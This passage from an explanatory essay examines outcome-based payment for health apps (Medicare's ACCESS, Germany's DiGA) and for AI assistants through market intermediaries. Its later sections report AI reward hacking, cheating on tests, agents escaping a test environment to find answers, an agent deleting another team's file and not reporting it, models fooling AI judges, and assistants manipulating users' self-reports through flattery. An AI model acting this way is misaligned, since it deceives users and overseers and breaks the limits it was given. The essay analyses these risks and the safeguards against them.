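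CMS anticipated this problem for blood pressure, which is often higher in a clinic than at home. If home readings show that a new patient doesn't have high blood pressure, the patient normally has to leave the scheme. A company that reports those readings can keep up to two months of payments, while one that hides them loses everything it received for that patient. The scheme has no similar rule for someone who joined during a bad month of depression.

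### Other ways to raise the success rate

Depression, anxiety and pain scores come from patients' own answers, unlike blood pressure, which has to be measured. The company collects those answers, so it could ask for them just after an encouraging session. Patients who like an app may also report more improvement than they've had. Medicare requires a separate question about how much the patient has changed overall. The answer could reveal suspicious scores, but it doesn't affect the payment. Having someone other than the company send the final questionnaire would be a stronger safeguard.

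ACCESS counts dropouts as failures, so companies can't improve their results by losing track of patients whose treatment isn't working. If 30% of patients leave, 71% of the rest have to succeed for the company to earn full payment. The company therefore has a good reason to keep patients involved, but ACCESS doesn't pay for time spent in the app. Occasional check-ins can be enough if they suit the patient's condition and the company reports its measurements.

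Companies can also look for patients who are likely to succeed. They can advertise directly to patients and propose extra medical exclusions for CMS to approve, though they can't exclude a whole condition. Measuring improvement from each patient's starting point makes very ill patients more attractive to companies, because someone whose depression score falls from 20 to 15 counts as a success despite still being quite ill.

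Patients with several illnesses are less attractive to the company because they have more targets to meet for the same fee. If a patient has an 80% chance of meeting each difficult target and the chances are independent, the chance of meeting them all falls from 80% with one target to 41% with four. The company can also get the full first-year fee for some patients whose heart and metabolic measures are already on target, if another clinician refers them.

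Another rule could discourage companies from sending patients elsewhere. Medicare reduces a company's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain services with someone else for the same condition. For depression, these services include a psychiatric evaluation. If 20% of patients started such services elsewhere, the company would lose 11% of its payment, unless it already faced a larger cut for poor results. The rule stops Medicare from paying twice for similar care, but the incentive it creates resembles the one to keep a shopper away from human staff. Patients can still see anyone, and companies must refer those whose needs they can't meet.

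### Germany's prescription apps

Germany relies more on testing an app before insurers commit to paying for it. The approved apps, known as DiGA from the German for "digital health applications", treat conditions such as depression, insomnia and back pain. Patients can get one with a prescription, or by asking their insurer if they have the right diagnosis. The public insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, have to pay for the apps.

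The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has three months to assess each application. It checks safety and data protection, and looks for evidence that the app improves patients' health or care. For a permanent listing, the company needs a study with a comparison group. If it doesn't have one yet, it can get a provisional listing, usually for a year, while it carries out the study.

The company largely sets its own price for the first year, then negotiates a lasting one with the insurers' national association. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides. The Digital Act of 2024 requires part of these prices to depend on performance from 1 January 2026. If the negotiated price is €200, at least €40 must depend on performance.

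The reform also provides for measuring how apps perform in everyday use. The planned measures include patients' satisfaction, their own reports of their health, and how long and how often they use the app. Insurers and the companies negotiate how performance affects the price, so more use doesn't automatically raise it. But if use counted towards the price, companies would have a reason to pursue the same engagement targets that can distort chatbots. An insomnia app might then score worse if patients slept well after three weeks and stopped using it.

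Use is still worth recording. An app for back pain can't help someone who never does the exercises, and an insurer would want to know if half of its patients gave up in the first week. Under a sensible contract, the insurer could use these figures to find apps that patients abandon, but wouldn't pay more for each extra hour of use.

Insurers have objected to first-year prices they can't negotiate, and to paying for provisionally listed apps before anyone has shown they work. App makers answer that a young company can't easily fund a large study without income. They also object to performance-based prices because recovery depends on the illness and the patient's cooperation as well as the app. That is true, but under a fixed price the insurer pays as much for an app that helps few people as for one that helps many. Tying a fifth of the price to performance is a fairly cautious compromise.

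| Risk | ACCESS | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported symptoms | Decide success for depression, anxiety and pain | Among the planned measures |
| Dropouts | Usually count as failures | May not answer later questions about their health |
| Natural recovery | Counts as success | A comparison study can rule it out before permanent listing, but everyday scores can't |
| Selection | Companies can seek out promising patients | Patients need a diagnosis, but companies can still advertise |

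### Using the control group

In the first year of ACCESS, CMS also assigns about one in ten people who try to join part of the scheme to a control group. They can't use that part for 12 months but keep their normal Medicare care. CMS plans to use the control group to evaluate ACCESS as a whole, not to decide what each company earns.

If 40% of the applicants assigned by lottery to a control group recovered from a bad spell of depression, Medicare could pay a company only for success above 40%. It would have to give the controls the same questionnaires as the company's patients, because insurance claims don't record how depressed someone feels. A company with 2,000 applicants would have about 200 controls, enough to estimate its effect to within about seven percentage points. For smaller companies, Medicare could combine the controls for each condition. But it would need to keep assigning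 controls, and CMS says it may end the lottery after the first year.

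## Could a personal assistant be paid for how well its users do?

Medicare can pay for lower blood pressure because doctors agree on how to measure it. People ask a personal assistant about everything from a visa form to a failing marriage, and there is no standard way to measure whether the assistant improved their lives. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025), Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman proposed an independent body, called a market intermediary, that would pool many users, find out what they want, measure whether they got it and pay assistant companies accordingly.

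Edelman had earlier advised people at Facebook, Twitter, Apple and Google on turning "time well spent" into a metric. He later called it naive to think that this would put technology on a better path, according to RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman, Co-Founder of Meaning Alignment Institute*. A company can track such a metric and still earn its money from something else, so the new proposal changes the source of its earnings.

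### How the intermediary would work

Klingefjord and Edelman illustrate their plan with car repairs, but Edelman applied it to assistants in an interview (The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*). An intermediary could bundle 10,000 people who use Claude for learning or personal growth. It would offer to pay Anthropic more than the company usually earns from these users if they do well, and less if they don't. Suppose all 10,000 want closer friendships and currently pay $20 a month each.

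In the five-part plan, an AI assessor interviews users about what they want and later checks whether they are getting it. For example, one person may miss old school friends, while another needs someone to call after a bereavement. Klingefjord and Edelman expect some benefits to be hard to measure, such as what a driver learns from a good mechanic. They also expect companies to try to game the results, for example by bribing customers for good reviews.

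The bundler groups people with similar needs and finds companies that might serve them. No company will negotiate with a single customer who pays $20 a month, but 10,000 of them bring in $2.4 million a year. Edelman would send the offer to the sales team that already deals with business customers.

The contract builder sets a price with a floor and a ceiling. A confident company can accept a low floor in return for a high ceiling, while a cautious one can choose a narrower range. If the fee rises steadily with the share of users who reach their goals, two such contracts might pay:

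| Users who reach their goals | Monthly fee per user, $14 to $30 range | Monthly fee per user, $18 to $23 range |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $17.20 | $19.00 |
| 36% | $19.76 | $19.80 |
| 60% | $23.60 | $21.00 |

A company that expects more than about 36% of users to succeed will prefer the wide range, so its choice shows how good it thinks its assistant is. The central mechanism assigns bundles to companies based on these bids and each company's past results. The fifth part, working capital, gives companies some money while they wait for the results.

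People who have no bargaining power alone could win outcome contracts by pooling together. But 10,000 users are only one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's paying subscribers. OpenAI might adjust its assistant's instructions for such a small group, but it would be very unlikely to retrain its main model for them. The payments would shape the model only if intermediaries accounted for a noticeable share of revenue. A reader commenting on the Meaning Alignment Institute's article added that a company could threaten to leave if the intermediary adopted a stricter measure, and users attached to its assistant might go with it.

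### Why AI might make it possible

Klingefjord and Edelman argue that outcome contracts are common only under three conditions. The two sides must be able to measure the benefit, as airlines can with flying hours. Checking the result must cost little compared with what the service is worth. And neither side must know much more than the other, or the better-informed side will write the contract in its own favor.

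They think AI relaxes all three. A language model can interview thousands of people in ordinary language, so contracts can cover benefits that aren't expressed as numbers. It also costs far less than human interviewers. And an independent assessor with its own records reduces the company's information advantage.

The argument about cost is the most convincing. Cheap interviews make it easier to ask people how they are, but they don't show whether the answers are accurate. The company behind the assistant would also still know more than the assessor, because it has every conversation and the assessor has only occasional check-ins. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that more accurate evaluation allows better incentives but costs the user more.

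### A trial with no published results

The Meaning Alignment Institute raised money to test the idea on 200 people. It planned to start with groups of 12 to 20, then give an AI system $20,000 to spend on what the 200 participants would find most meaningful. It later confirmed that the test was funded and well under way.

The June 2025 article announced the trial for that summer, while an undated funding proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, scheduled it for the autumn. In the proposal, the intermediary would spend $100 per person on social events and activities, and pay the organisers only if participants reported a meaningful experience. A control group would spend its own money in the usual way. So even a successful trial would have tested outcome-based payments to event organisers, not to AI companies.

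In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute was still looking for people to try an app that suggests activities for friends, and planned to add contracts once the app worked well (*Looking for testers for a Social App*). Its newsletter had announced no trial results by April 2026, and none seem to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether the full trial took place. The institute had also warned that 200 participants wouldn't include the people who would try to cheat a larger system.

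### A later version and an older one

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes the intermediary in a broader plan to align AI, markets and governments with what people value. It focuses more on what the assessor should record. A record of someone's choices doesn't show whether they love a product or are addicted to it, so the paper proposes recording values, meaning the things a person attends to when making a choice that matters to them.

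Edelman and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which an AI model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with slogans but on reflection cared more about things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair. This is good evidence that an AI interviewer can get people past slogans, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's life improved. They call their general approach "still mostly theoretical" and leave open how to measure benefits in a way that resists manipulation.

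*Buy Health, Not Health Care* (Hanson, 1994) proposed something similar for medicine, because patients want health but buy care. Patients would buy large life and disability insurance policies from their health care providers, who would lose money if the patient died or became disabled. A third party, who must be unable to harm the patient, would pay to be the beneficiary.

Suppose a medical group sells a policy that pays $1 million if the patient dies within a year. A treatment that cuts the risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point would save the group $1,000 on average, so the group would gain by offering any such treatment that costs less than that. If the patient's risk of dying is 1%, the right to collect is worth about $10,000, and selling that right would cover much of the cost of the policy.

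Few people took up the idea. Twenty-nine years later, Hanson counted four citations, one of them a self-citation (Overcoming Bias' *Buy Health Update*). But the proposal has a great advantage over a wellbeing score, because survival can be measured without relying on patients' reports, which others can influence. Most of what an assistant does for people has no result as clear as survival.

### Measuring a better life

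Friendships depend on work, health, luck and other people, so the intermediary would need a control group to isolate the assistant's effect. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a good assistant raises a user's rating by 0.1 points in a year. Suppose also that the intermediary has 10,000 volunteers and pays each person in the control group $240, the price of a year's subscription, to go without an assistant.

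| Controls | Margin of error | Payments to controls |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.28 points | $48,000 |
| 1,000 | ±0.13 points | $240,000 |
| 5,000 | ±0.08 points | $1.2 million |

Only the largest control group would be big enough to distinguish this assistant from a useless one, and it would cost as much as the other 5,000 people pay in subscriptions. Even then, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.02 and 0.18 points, so the company's bonus could vary ninefold. Adjusting for how people rated their lives at the start would narrow this range somewhat. Real experiments on online products also need large groups. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* describes a plan to recruit 15,000 people to test alternative ways of ranking social media posts.

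A cheaper method would be to randomly assign each user to one of two assistants. Everyone would have an assistant, but the results would only show which one was better, not whether both were making people lonelier.

An average can also hide serious harm. If 9,900 people gain 0.2 points and 100 people lose 5, the average still rises by about 0.15. Paying instead for each person who reaches their own goal would lead companies to look for users with modest goals, or encourage users to set them. Someone who wants to text a brother once a month is much easier to help than someone who has no friends.

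The delay is less of a problem financially. If the company didn't receive half of the $2.4 million until the end of the year, that money would arrive about six months late on average, and borrowing the same amount at 10% interest would cost about $6 per user. But companies replace their models every few months. If payment depended on whether career advice had worked after five years, a company would be rewarded or punished for a model it had long since retired.

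The assessor would also need a lot of personal information. Klingefjord and Edelman's trial design includes information about participants' finances, their sources of meaning and the people close to them. The assistant company may already hold much of this, so users would be trusting a second organisation with it. Friends who had never signed up would also appear in the records. The assessor could give the company only group totals, but an auditor who suspected fraud would need to see individual interviews.

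Someone also has to pay the assessor. Klingefjord and Edelman want intermediaries to be audited non-profits that compete for users and have transparent methods, but even a non-profit needs income. If it took a percentage of what it paid to companies, it would gain from giving high scores, and if it kept the payments withheld for failures, it would gain from giving low ones. A fixed fee per member avoids both problems.

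Competition could make assessors more lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose the credit rating agency that offered the best grade, and an assistant company could similarly refuse to work with a strict assessor. Edelman acknowledges in the interview that a body negotiating for tens of thousands of people could become very powerful, and that others might copy the idea badly.

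### When the assistant changes the answer

An assistant may talk to someone every day for a year, and at the end the assessor asks that person how things are going. What the assessor records is

recorded gain = real gain + change in how the person reports + chance

A large control group reduces the part due to chance. It doesn't remove the change in reporting, because the assistant caused that too. Consider two assistants for lonely people, with invented numbers:

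| Assistant | Real gain | Change in reporting | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages users to ring their friends | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Keeps users company and praises them | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The second assistant earns more, and a bigger trial would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong answer. This influence could be as simple as bringing up a happy memory just before the check-in, or reminding users how much they and the assistant have achieved together. An assistant that handles a user's email might even offer to fill in the questionnaire.

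People also misjudge their results when nobody is trying to mislead them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents made 186 trades for a self-selected group of participants. People represented by a weaker model got worse deals but didn't notice. In an experiment summarised by ScienceToStartup, people gained most when an AI acted for them but preferred one that advised them. If users can't tell which assistant made them more money, they may find it even harder to tell which one improved their friendships.

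An assistant can also change what its users want. Someone who subscribed for help making friends may decide after six months that talking to the assistant is enough. An assessor would judge this a complete success by the user's new goal but a failure by the original one. Edelman and colleagues warn of "value collapse", in which people drift from the many things they cared about towards thin goals that are easy to optimise.

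Holding everyone to their original goals would be wrong too. A good adviser might help someone who wanted more friends realise that they need to make peace with their sister instead, and a contract with fixed goals would treat that as a failure. Edelman and colleagues would accept a change if the new value corrects a mistake or omission in the old one. For example, someone who has always valued blunt honesty might learn to combine it with tact. The assessor could ask people to explain why they changed their minds. But an assistant that can talk someone into a bad goal can just as easily give them a good explanation for it, and Edelman and colleagues list telling real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

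The assessor could partly protect against this by interviewing people before they first use the assistant, then later showing them that interview and asking whether they still agree with it. It could also ask for facts, such as how often they saw a friend last month, and check with the friend if both agree. Or it could move users to a different assistant for a month before the final interview. Gratitude towards the first assistant would probably fade in that time, but a real friendship should last. Most of these checks make the assessment slower and more intrusive, and an assistant could still schedule lots of pointless meetings with friends.

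Payments should be small when a metric is easy to game, and a company that talks to its users every day can probably influence their answers with little effort. When asked in the interview about people who would exploit such systems, Edelman said that many others were working on trust and verification, and that the institute concentrates on finding deals that benefit both sides. This is not very reassuring, because paying for a score gives people a new reason to manipulate it.

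### When the model learns to cheat

Reward hacking could lead a company to manipulate its users without anyone deciding to. A coding model trained to pass tests may learn to edit the tests instead of writing correct code. This can happen even if the model isn't motivated by money. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

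If an assistant company trained its model on the outcomes it bills for, the model could learn to do whatever raises users' scores, as models trained on feedback from simulated users did. The fee alone is less likely to have this effect. In 240 runs with real models, Su (2026, *Incentive-Responsive Agents*) found that describing incentives in the prompt made no detectable difference to how often the models succeeded. Su also shows mathematically that an agent rewarded for its own unchecked claims does best by always claiming success. In a simulation, a system that tied an agent's resources to verified results cut gaming from 33.3% to 11.5%.

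Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
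| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. The best scores show that developers can make this kind of cheating rare. But these tasks have rules that an agent visibly breaks when it cheats, and a model that does well on them could still flatter a lonely person.

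Testers may also miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. All five models tested cheated, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An assessor therefore shouldn't rely on the assistant's own account of how it helped.

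Models can fool AI judges more directly. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues wrote a program that gave every question the same meaningless answer, designed to confuse the judge. It scored a win rate of 86.5% on a popular benchmark where a language model compares answers. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described a model that stopped solving problems during training and produced only opening phrases such as "Thought process:", because the AI judge often marked these as correct. Today's judges are stronger, but training works like a long search for the judge's mistakes. An intermediary's AI interviewer would be open to the same search, though the assistant would have to influence it through the user's answers.

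### Simpler ways to protect users

A company could charge for narrow results that someone else records. For example, it might earn $5 when its assistant gets a user's deposit back from a landlord or a refund from an airline. Flattering the user can't produce these results, so this avoids the problem of self-reports. But the airline might have paid anyway, and few requests to an assistant have such a clear result. The company would also have a reason to put its best engineers to work on refunds rather than on good advice about a marriage, which would earn it nothing.

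Subscription refunds need no assessor, because users decide when they are dissatisfied. Refunds work well for obvious failures, such as an agent that never finishes a job. They don't help someone who is happy with bad advice, and returning a $20 fee does little for a user who has paid a $2,000 tax penalty.

Making the company pay for the damage would be a stronger incentive. Xu and colleagues simulated this for employees who deliver code written by an AI agent. When the firm only paid for tokens, employees delivered everything, and the defects left the firm with a loss. When the firm paid bonuses for correct work and charged fines matched to the damage, employees delivered work only if the expected bonus exceeded the expected fine, and the firm made a small profit. But they also held back some correct work. An assistant company facing large fines might similarly refuse to discuss tax at all.

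Another option is a fixed fee combined with a legal duty of loyalty, which would require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own. Lawyers already owe their clients such a duty, and the legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for extending a version of it to online companies that hold people's data. Britain partly adopted this approach for financial advice at the end of 2012, when it banned advisers from taking commission on new investment advice and made them charge clients an agreed fee.

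A duty of loyalty could forbid a company from making users dependent on its assistant, without anyone having to score the users' lives. It could also cover kinds of manipulation that no contract had anticipated. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) provides some indirect support. In simulated markets where AI sellers knew more than their customers, giving the sellers goals that included other people's welfare moved much of the gain to customers. Reputation and the ability to verify the service had less clear effects.

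It is hard to decide what loyalty requires when a user asks for praise, and to prove that a company broke its duty. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019 partly because company directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the behaviour the law would forbid. A fixed fee also gives the company a reason to spend less on each answer.

Independent audits could provide some of the missing proof. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether the company trains its model on return visits or users' ratings, which users can't find out for themselves. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding paper defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. MINT also reports a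 testing arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, so it can't train a model to pass those tests.

An audit doesn't change what a company earns, and an audit done in January is weak evidence about a model released in March. An audit's value also depends on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report. If the law imposed a duty of loyalty, a regulator could appoint the auditor and use the findings in court, so users wouldn't have to prove on their own that an assistant they liked had been working against them.
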